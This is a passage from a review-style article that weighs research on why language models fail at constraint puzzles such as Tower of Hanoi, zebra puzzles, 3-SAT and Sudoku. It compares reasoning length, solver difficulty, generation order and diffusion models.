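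Their multiplication experiment is more persuasive about the cause. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to write numbers as polynomials, so that 7,869 became $7x^3+8x^2+6x+9$ and each digit was labeled with its place. With this prompt, Flash was more accurate than the stronger Pro model was with a plain prompt.

This explanation is the most convincing account of the Tower of Hanoi results, but all eight tasks are serial, so it has not been tested on a problem that requires guessing.

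### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

The Apple researchers also found traces that were too long. On easy puzzles, Claude often reached a correct solution early and then tried wrong ones. In one trace on the two-disk Tower of Hanoi, it repeated its correct three-move answer six times.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They found this effect on a set of 200 zebra puzzles with grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8, among other tasks, but not on standard sets of arithmetic word problems. They estimated that a model that made no wrong turns could fill in the largest grid in about 6,400 tokens, and they allowed 16,000 for reasoning.

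They forced different lengths of reasoning by stating a token budget in the prompt, with keywords such as "think harder", or by using the effort settings of OpenAI's models. To study natural length, they gave no budget, sampled five answers to each puzzle and ranked them from shortest to longest. They then compared the accuracy of all the shortest answers with that of all the second shortest, and so on.

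Claude Opus 4, o3 and R1 all became less accurate as the natural length of their answers increased, and R1 declined most. When length was forced, only R1 got clearly worse at every grid size. Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered as its budget grew. The changes for o3 were mostly within the margin of error, except on the largest grids, where longer reasoning helped. Those were also the only grids without distracting clues, which may be why o3 did better there.

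The two results support different conclusions. Ranking answers to the same puzzle controls for differences in difficulty between puzzles, but it can't show that the extra length caused the errors. A model that takes a wrong turn early runs into contradictions and writes more while trying to resolve them, so the mistake may have caused the length. The longest traces fit this explanation, since they contained many abandoned hypotheses and repeated doubts about earlier deductions. Cutting such a trace short might not correct the answer.

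Forcing models to reason for longer comes closer to an experiment, and there the harm was smaller. But asking for a larger budget lengthened the reasoning only modestly, so the comparison covers a limited range. Gema and colleagues have good evidence that a long trace is a warning sign on zebra puzzles, but much weaker evidence that a larger budget hurts. In the pencil-puzzle results described earlier, each increase in the effort setting raised GPT-5.2's score.

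### Problems that are hard for a solver

If models fail because the puzzles require too much search, they should do worst on the problems that take a solver the most steps. The dip in accuracy near 4.27 clauses per variable in random 3-SAT fits this explanation, but the number of clauses changes along with the difficulty, so models might just be reacting to the density of clauses.

Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, separates clause density from solver difficulty by using pairs of formulas that have nearly the same density but differ greatly in difficulty. Each formula comes from a graph in which every line is a true/false variable and every point requires either an odd or an even number of the lines meeting there to be true.

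If three points are joined in a triangle and each must have an odd number of true lines, no solution exists. Every true line counts at two points, so the three counts must add up to an even number, but three odd numbers add up to an odd one. All of Verma's paired formulas have no solution for this reason, though the required numbers can be a mix of odd and even.

In the easy formula of each pair, the graph is a ladder. A solver can prove that no solution exists by working from one end to the other, keeping track of only a little information at each rung. In the hard formula, the graph is an expander, in which every group of points has many lines leading out of it. Even the shortest proof of the kind standard solvers build grows exponentially with the size of the expander.

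The solver Glucose confirmed the difference, reaching 3.3 times as many contradictions on the expanders as on the ladders at about 12 unknowns and 51 times as many at about 60. Verma then asked three models whether each of the same 243 formulas had a solution. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

| Formulas | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
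|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder (easy for the solver) | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Expander (hard for the solver) | 18 | 53 | 30 |
| Gap, ladder minus expander | +20 | −32 | +17 |
| Random, no solution (easiest for the solver) | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Random, with a solution | 92 | 100 | 38 |

Two models did better on the formulas that were easier for the solver, but Llama 4 did much worse on them. Across all three models the gap was 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. The models also did very badly on the random formulas without a solution, even though the solver handled those fastest.

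A second test used the pigeonhole problem, which asks whether $n+1$ pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only $n$ holes. Verma renamed the unknowns and shuffled the clauses without changing the formula's logic. Llama 3.3 had judged all five standard versions correctly, but its accuracy on the shuffled ones was 6.7%. This suggests that it had recognised a familiar formula. Llama 4 got nearly everything wrong on both versions.

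Verma states several important limits. The accuracy test covered only three models, none of them reasoning models. Verma left a fourth, gpt-oss-120b, out of the main results because it gave no usable verdict on 78% of the formulas. The test used formulas with only 12 to 30 unknowns, whereas the 51-fold difference comes from much larger ones. At the three smallest sizes, the solver's ratio was between 3.3 and 3.6. The shuffling test used only five original formulas.

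The yes/no format is the largest weakness. None of the paired formulas has a solution, so a model's score on them is how often it answered "no solution". A model that always gave that answer would score 100% on both the ladders and the expanders without reasoning, so the scores in the table may reflect a tendency to favor one answer. Verma didn't ask the models to show a solution or a proof.

A separate test measured how many tokens one reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, used. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, its median was 8,385 on the expanders and 9,998 on the ladders, so it used more on the formulas that were easier for the solver. With larger formulas and twice the limit, the difference was not significant. On the random formulas without a solution, every run that gave a verdict used all 16,384 tokens. A model may keep looking for a solution that doesn't exist, while a solver can stop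 as soon as it finds a contradiction.

### Lookahead that doesn't affect the choice

A trace can also contain a search that has little effect on the answer. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in the board game four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on any free square of a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers chose it partly because models are less likely to have memorised it than chess.

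The analysis covered 9,696 traces from 14 models whose full reasoning was available. GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree of the moves the original model considered, the replies it expected, and so on. The deepest line in a trace averaged only 1.78 moves, counting both players' moves. Earlier research estimated that people look four to six moves ahead in the same game, but it inferred that depth from their choices, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

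Models that considered more first moves won more games. After controlling for the number of first moves, looking further ahead made no detectable difference. The researchers then tried to predict each model's choice from the tree of moves it had considered. One method worked back from the ends of the lines, assuming that each player picks the best move available. The other judged only the position after the first move. The second method predicted the choices better for every model, whereas the first works better for human players.

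For more direct evidence, the researchers cut paragraphs from three models' reasoning traces and had the models choose again. Removing the whole discussion of the chosen move, along with the final decision, changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. When the researchers put back only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate effects, the choice changed in at most 4.5% of turns. Putting back the deeper lookahead as well made almost no further difference.

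Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out future moves but don't act on them. But the average trace went no further than the opponent's first reply, so the models often had little deeper analysis to act on. The result also may not carry over to constraint problems. In 3-SAT, a wrong guess eventually produces a contradiction, and R1 did return to the choice that had caused it. In a board game, the model gets no such signal that a sequence of moves was bad until somebody wins.

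### Search cost, length, surface form and lost state

No single explanation covers all four Apple puzzles. The amount of search required best explains the results on River Crossing. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble when the boat held four, however many pairs there were, and most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The prompts are worded almost identically, and the harder puzzle is far smaller than the ones with 100 pairs. But Tower of Hanoi needs no search at all, and Verma's results suggest that a solver's workload is not a reliable measure of difficulty for a model.

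Length explains the failures on Tower of Hanoi, where a model has hundreds of chances to make an error. It can't explain failures on an 11-move puzzle, and Gemini got 197 crossings right, so a long answer isn't always a problem. The ferry solution repeats the same two crossings with a new pair each time, whereas the next move in Tower of Hanoi depends on the position in a nested pattern. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) likewise treats the growth of the solution as only one of three properties that determine how well a model can learn a puzzle, along with the number of possible moves and how local the effects of each move are.

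The evidence that surface form causes failures comes mostly from non-reasoning models, such as Llama 3.3 on the shuffled pigeonhole formulas and GPT-4 on Blocksworld with disguised words. Reasoning models seem less sensitive to surface form, though R1's search was less orderly when a formula appeared as a restaurant order. Familiar notation may also help a model find a good method, which would make it hard to separate the effect of surface form from that of the amount of search required.

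The other three proposed causes all make a model more likely to lose track of the position. A longer answer gives it more chances to do so, a search requires it to remember which values were guesses, and unfamiliar symbols are harder to copy correctly. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, list losing track among the common failures of six models on nine puzzles, including graph colouring, Sudoku and SAT. The models included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which both now have stronger successors. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain puzzle size.

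Utsho and colleagues interpret these abrupt drops as a sign of brittle rules of thumb, because they expect the accuracy of real step-by-step reasoning to decline gradually. The 99.9% calculation shows why that conclusion doesn't follow. The researchers also define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, and any falling curve has such a point.

To test whether a model fails because it loses track of the position, researchers can give it an accurate record as it works. Dellibarda Varela's group did this between requests on Tower of Hanoi, and Gemini still failed. In the pencil puzzle tests, GPT-5.2 did much better when a program kept the board for it, but the program also reported which rules the model had broken, so it's unclear from those tests how much of the gain came from the accurate position alone.

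## Whether left-to-right generation is itself the obstacle

Language models may also fail on constraint problems because they generate text from left to right. Each token is final once the model has written it, but the digit in the first blank cell of a Sudoku may depend on the digit in the last. If this is the obstacle, a model that can fill in its answer in any order should do much better.

Experiments with small models support part of this idea. A fixed writing order is a severe handicap for a model that has to answer directly. But a left-to-right model that learns a better order can solve most of the same puzzles.

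### The order of writing and the order of deduction

Suppose the top row of a 4 × 4 Sudoku starts with two blanks, followed by 3 and 4, and there is a 1 further down the second column. The second cell can't be 1, so it must be 2, and the first cell must then be 1. A solver who fills in the second cell first needs only one deduction per cell. A model that writes the row in reading order must work out both cells while computing the token for the first.

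The order in which a solver can deduce the cells therefore differs from the order in which the model writes them. On a full grid, the first blank may depend on a long series of deductions about cells all over it. This is an example of the difficulty of choosing an answer's first value, which Lin and colleagues proved. Left-to-right generation might also hurt by preventing the model from changing a digit that turns out to be wrong.

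### Training in a solver's order

The strongest evidence that order matters comes from Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*. They trained a left-to-right transformer with 42 million parameters on about 1.8 million Sudokus. The model wrote each cell as three tokens, for row, column and digit, so it could fill in the grid in any order while still generating text from left to right.

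The researchers used a conventional solver to get a good order, giving it seven strategies that people use on Sudokus. The solver never guessed, and they dropped every puzzle it couldn't finish. Two of the strategies place a digit, and the other five rule out candidates. The training text listed the cells in the order the solver filled them but left out the eliminations in between.

| Order of cells in training | Cells correct (%) | Puzzles solved (%) |
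|---|---|---|
| Random | about 52 | about 1 |
| Left to right, top to bottom | 58.6 | 7.2 |
| Solver's order | 94.2 | 87.2 |
| Solver's order, with beam search | 98.0 | 94.2 |

Beam search here keeps the five most probable partial answers at each step instead of one. The models in the first three rows used the same architecture and puzzles, so the rise from 7.2% to 87.2% comes from the order alone.

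Most of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong cell to fill next. When the solver supplied the next cell to fill, the model got 99.0% of the digits right. The same hints raised the accuracy of the model trained in random order only from about 52% to 54.6%. Shah and colleagues suggest that this model spent its training on cells too hard to work out at that point, and so never properly learned the easy deductions.

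They also looked for signs that the model kept track of which digits were still possible in each cell. They stopped it partway through a puzzle and asked for a digit in every blank cell, including those it would not have chosen next. If the solver had three candidates left for a cell, they compared those with the model's three highest-scoring digits. On average, the two sets overlapped by 93.2% when 35 cells were filled and by 99.4% when 75 were. Three random digits would overlap by a third on average.

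No training text mentioned candidates, so this is good evidence that the model learned something like a candidate list. It is indirect, though. The solver supplied the number of candidates, the test covered only puzzles that the model solved, and the researchers read the model's output scores, not its internal state.

Order mattered less on logic grids, where the model solved 79.4% of the puzzles after training in a fixed order and 91.2% after training in the solver's order. Shah and colleagues think the fixed-order score is high because many of the test puzzles were small.

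The general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given four solved examples, solved none of 3,000 Sudoku puzzles of the same kind and got about 10% of the cells right, no better than guessing.

The study's main limitation is that none of its puzzles requires backtracking. If a puzzle requires a guess, no order of filling the cells makes every step a deduction. The method also needs a solver to produce the order, and that solver could solve the puzzle without the model.

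### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model doesn't have to write in a set order. The usual kind, masked diffusion, trains on texts with a random share of the tokens hidden, and learns to predict them from the visible tokens on both sides. To generate an answer, it starts with every position hidden. At each step it predicts all the hidden positions and fills in one or more of them. In the 4 × 4 row, it could fill in the second cell first if it gave its prediction there a higher probability.

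Standard masked diffusion frees the order but doesn't allow revision, because a token stays fixed once the model has filled it in.

In *Beyond Autoregression* (2024), Jiacheng Ye's group reported that diffusion models beat left-to-right models on Countdown, Sudoku and SAT. Their explanation is that some steps of a left-to-right answer depend on parts the model hasn't written yet, which makes those steps much harder to learn than others.

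He, Welleck and Fried (2026) trained small models from scratch in *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* to find out which feature of diffusion matters. The Sudoku and logic grid models had 21.5 million parameters, and the Countdown models had 6.4 million. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Sudoku | Logic grids | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 5.5 | 54.7 | 2.6 |
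| Left to right, trained to predict later tokens too | 53.6 | 68.8 | 8.6 |
| Diffusion, random order | 12.1 | 26.6 | 17.9 |
| Diffusion, most confident position first | 80.2 | 96.9 | 27.3 |

Diffusion in a random order was only slightly better than left-to-right generation on Sudoku, and worse on logic grids. The large gain came from first filling in the position the model was most confident about, even though it chose among only eight positions at a time.

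The second row is the most informative because its model wrote its answer strictly from left to right and never changed a token, yet solved about ten times as many Sudokus as the ordinary left-to-right model. At each step it also predicted all the later cells, then discarded them. The calculations behind these predictions still influenced the next digit, so in the 4 × 4 row, work on the second cell could inform the first. He and colleagues call these predictions latent tokens.

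An experiment on 36 × 36 Sudokus tested whether the extra computation alone could explain the gain. A version of the model that kept the extra positions but was trained only on the next token did worse as the number of positions grew. The gain therefore depends on training the model to predict the later cells. Unlike in an ordinary language model, however, each position in this model can draw on positions to its right.

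Countdown was hard for every version. Unlike the Sudokus that Shah's group selected, it requires a player to try combinations, and confidence is a poor guide when no first move is forced.

Other results show how much the rule for choosing the next cell matters. *Leveraging Pretrained Language Models as Energy Functions for Glauber Dynamics Text Diffusion* reprints Sudoku scores from a 2025 study of masked diffusion models with 6 million parameters. The models solved 6.9% of puzzles with the standard random order, 18.5% when the most probable digit went first, and 89.5% when the cell with the widest gap between its two most probable digits went first. He and colleagues got 80.2% with a larger model and a rule similar to the one that scored 18.5%, so these scores depend heavily on the set-up.

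The same paper also tests revision with its own 7-million-parameter model, which writes a complete answer and then predicts every cell again. The cells are in random order, not the order a solver would follow. The model solved 42.3% of the puzzles after one round of revision and 91.8% after three. Repeated revision can therefore make up for a poor order.

### Large models that answer without working

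All of those models learned a single kind of puzzle from scratch. To compare large general models, Zhong, Gu and colleagues (*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, 2026) generated 150 random Sudokus, used 50 for fine-tuning and tested on the other 100. They prompted the models to output only the finished grid, so the scores are for answers without written reasoning.

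| Model | Type | Parameters | Solved without fine-tuning | Solved after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-flash | Diffusion | 100 billion | 78 | – |
| Qwen3-80B-next | Left to right | 80 billion | 63 | – |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 7 billion | 9 | 80, after 10 passes over the data |
| Qwen3-8B | Left to right | 8 billion | 0 | 55, after 50 passes over the data |

Dream-7B learned much faster from the 50 examples. After 10 passes, Qwen3-8B had reached only 15. The comparison between the two largest models is weaker, because they differ in size and training data as well as in how they generate text. The puzzles may also have been easy, since the one printed in the paper starts with 40 of its 81 cells filled.

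Left-to-right models did better on logic grids. Qwen3-80B-next solved 95.6% of ZebraLogic, whose standard prompt asks for reasoning before the answer, while the diffusion model LLaDA-flash solved at most 82.1%. Diffusion models lose accuracy when they fill in several tokens at once, because the model can't base its choice of one on the others. LLaDA-flash generates answers in blocks, and its score fell from 82.1% with blocks of 32 tokens to 50.8% with blocks of 128.

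Zhong and colleagues express this loss as a formula. If a model fills in a group of tokens $Y=(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ at once, given the text $X$, its error is at least

$$C(Y\mid X)=\sum_i H(y_i\mid X)-H(Y\mid X),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose two cells must contain 1 and 2, and both arrangements are equally likely. Each cell alone has one bit of uncertainty and so does the pair, which makes $C=1+1-1=1$ bit. A model that fills in both cells at once will write the same digit twice half the time. A model that fills in one and then the other never will.

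In a Sudoku with a single solution, a perfect solver has no uncertainty about which digit goes where, but a real model that hasn't worked this out can still write a wrong digit.

### The factorization curse

Critics of left-to-right models sometimes call the underlying problem the factorization curse, a term from a 2024 paper by Kitouni and colleagues. Probability theory allows a model to generate two cells $a$ and $b$ in either order:

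$$p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b\mid a)=p(b)\,p(a\mid b).$$

Both products are exact, so neither order rules out any answer in principle, but one product may be much harder to compute than the other. In the 4 × 4 row, if $a$ is the first cell and $b$ the second, computing $p(a)$ means working out $b$ along the way, whereas $p(b)$ and $p(a\mid b)$ each take one simple deduction. A model that always generates $a$ first has to learn the harder calculation.

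Wang and colleagues apply this argument to Sudoku. They trained left-to-right and masked diffusion models of matched size from scratch. The left-to-right models solved 0% of the puzzles, while the diffusion models solved nearly all of them. Giving the left-to-right models the row, column and box of every cell did not help. Larger models also scored 0%, though the paper gives the range of model sizes as 12 to 60 million parameters in one place and 22 to 134 million in another. The researchers conclude that the failure is structural, since an early mistake spreads and the model cannot go back and correct it.

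Other evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Shah's model also generated from left to right and couldn't change a token once it was written, yet it solved 87.2% of its puzzles after training in a better order. The handicap therefore comes from a fixed order that isn't adapted to the puzzle. Size and training seem to matter too, since Qwen3-80B-next solved 63 of Zhong's 100 puzzles in reading order without fine-tuning, although those puzzles may have been easier.

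One of Wang and colleagues' designs also weakens the case that left-to-right generation is the obstacle. It repeatedly picks the block of cells it can predict with the least uncertainty and writes that block from left to right. It solved nearly every Sudoku, and its training became faster and steadier as the blocks grew from 3 cells to 18, or two rows. A model can evidently solve Sudoku while writing long runs of cells in reading order if it can choose where to start. The other studies' left-to-right models, trained in a fixed order, also scored between 5% and 10%, not 0%, so something else about the training may have held Wang's models back.

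Their path-finding task shows more clearly where the argument holds. Five branches lead out from a starting point, and the model must write the path to a goal at the end of one of them. The prompt lists the connections in shuffled order. The model has to know which branch ends at the goal to write the first step correctly. The left-to-right models guessed and were right about 20% of the time. Diffusion models reached nearly 100%, although some training runs got stuck. In a successful run, the model filled in the point next to the goal and worked backwards.

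Working backwards from the goal requires no choices, because only one connection leads into each point. A left-to-right model could work backwards too if it were free to write the path in reverse before giving its answer, but the experiment allowed only the answer.

Standard masked diffusion did worse than left-to-right generation on a task that required inferring a linear rule from 20 examples and applying it to new inputs. The left-to-right models learned the task reliably, but the diffusion models often failed when the rule had 20 terms.

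### Small recurrent networks on Sudoku-Extreme

Some networks that don't write text have done very well on Sudoku. In successive papers, small recurrent networks trained on only 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of difficult puzzles, solved 55.0%, 87.4% and 98.75% of its 422,786 test puzzles. Sghaier and colleagues (2026) reported the last figure, which *The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026) describes as the best for a reasoning model trained by gradient descent.

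A recurrent network repeatedly applies the same weights to a representation of the whole grid. Each pass can change the provisional value of every cell, and the network gives its answer only after the last pass, so it does not have to settle the cells one at a time in a fixed order.

He and Wu go further with a network that doesn't use gradient descent. Trained on 1,000 solved puzzles, it solves the entire test set. Each rule $k$ has a pressure $\theta_k$ that pushes the grid away from breaking that rule. If $c_k(x)$ measures how badly the current grid $x$ breaks the rule, and $\tau_k$ sets how quickly the pressure responds, then, leaving out a term that lets old pressure fade,

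$$\tau_k\frac{d\theta_k}{dt}=c_k(x).$$

If a row contains two 5s, the pressure against that pair keeps growing until one of them changes. The network therefore can't settle on a grid that breaks a rule, and it keeps going until it reaches one that breaks none. One puzzle took 952 sweeps through its 81 cells. He and Wu point out that an established local search method, which gives more weight to rules that stay broken, works on the same principle.

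We can infer little about general language models from these results. The network receives a grid already divided into 81 cells and is trained on one set of rules. A language model has to read the rules, work out what the unknowns are, choose a method and keep track of its position in a line of text. The recurrent network can't attempt the guest list. An ordinary solver also handles 9 × 9 Sudokus without training, and nobody takes that as evidence about how language models should generate text.

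The small language models from Shah's, He's and Wang's groups were also each trained for a single kind of puzzle. A recurrent network and a chatbot differ in nearly every way, but each of these groups compared models that differ mainly in how they order or predict the cells, which makes their experiments more useful.

Shah's group compared their left-to-right model with a specialised network from 2018 that passes messages between the cells of the grid for several rounds. On 18,000 puzzles from the 2018 study, the specialised network solved 96.6% and the left-to-right model, with beam search, solved 95.4%. A good order brought the left-to-right model close to the specialised network on Sudokus of this kind.

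### Working in writing before the answer

The small left-to-right models in these experiments could write only the answer. The experiments therefore help to explain why direct answers to constraint problems fail, but they don't test whether a left-to-right model can solve the problems when it writes out its working.

Written reasoning lets a model solve the cells in a different order from the one in which it writes the answer. On the 4 × 4 row, it can write that the second cell is 2, so the first is 1, and then copy the digits into its answer in reading order. It can also correct mistakes in its working before the answer begins, as reasoning models do, so the claim that left-to-right models cannot revise their output is true only of the answer itself.

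A model that is free to write in another order may still write mostly left to right when it reasons in words, since explanations mostly run forwards. Zhong and colleagues measured the order in which LLaDA-flash filled in tokens within each block, on a scale where 1 means strictly left to right. It scored above 0.8 on mathematics, reasoning and code. On Sudoku, where the grid has no natural starting point, the diffusion models tended to fill in the easier blanks first.

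A recurrent network overwrites the old digit when it changes a cell, but when a reasoning model revises a digit in writing, the old one remains in the text, and the model may go on relying on values it should have dropped, as R1 did on 3-SAT. A model that can overwrite its working might avoid such errors. None of these studies ran the comparison needed to test this, which would train a left-to-right model and a diffusion model on the same puzzles, let both write out their working, and give them the same amount of computation.
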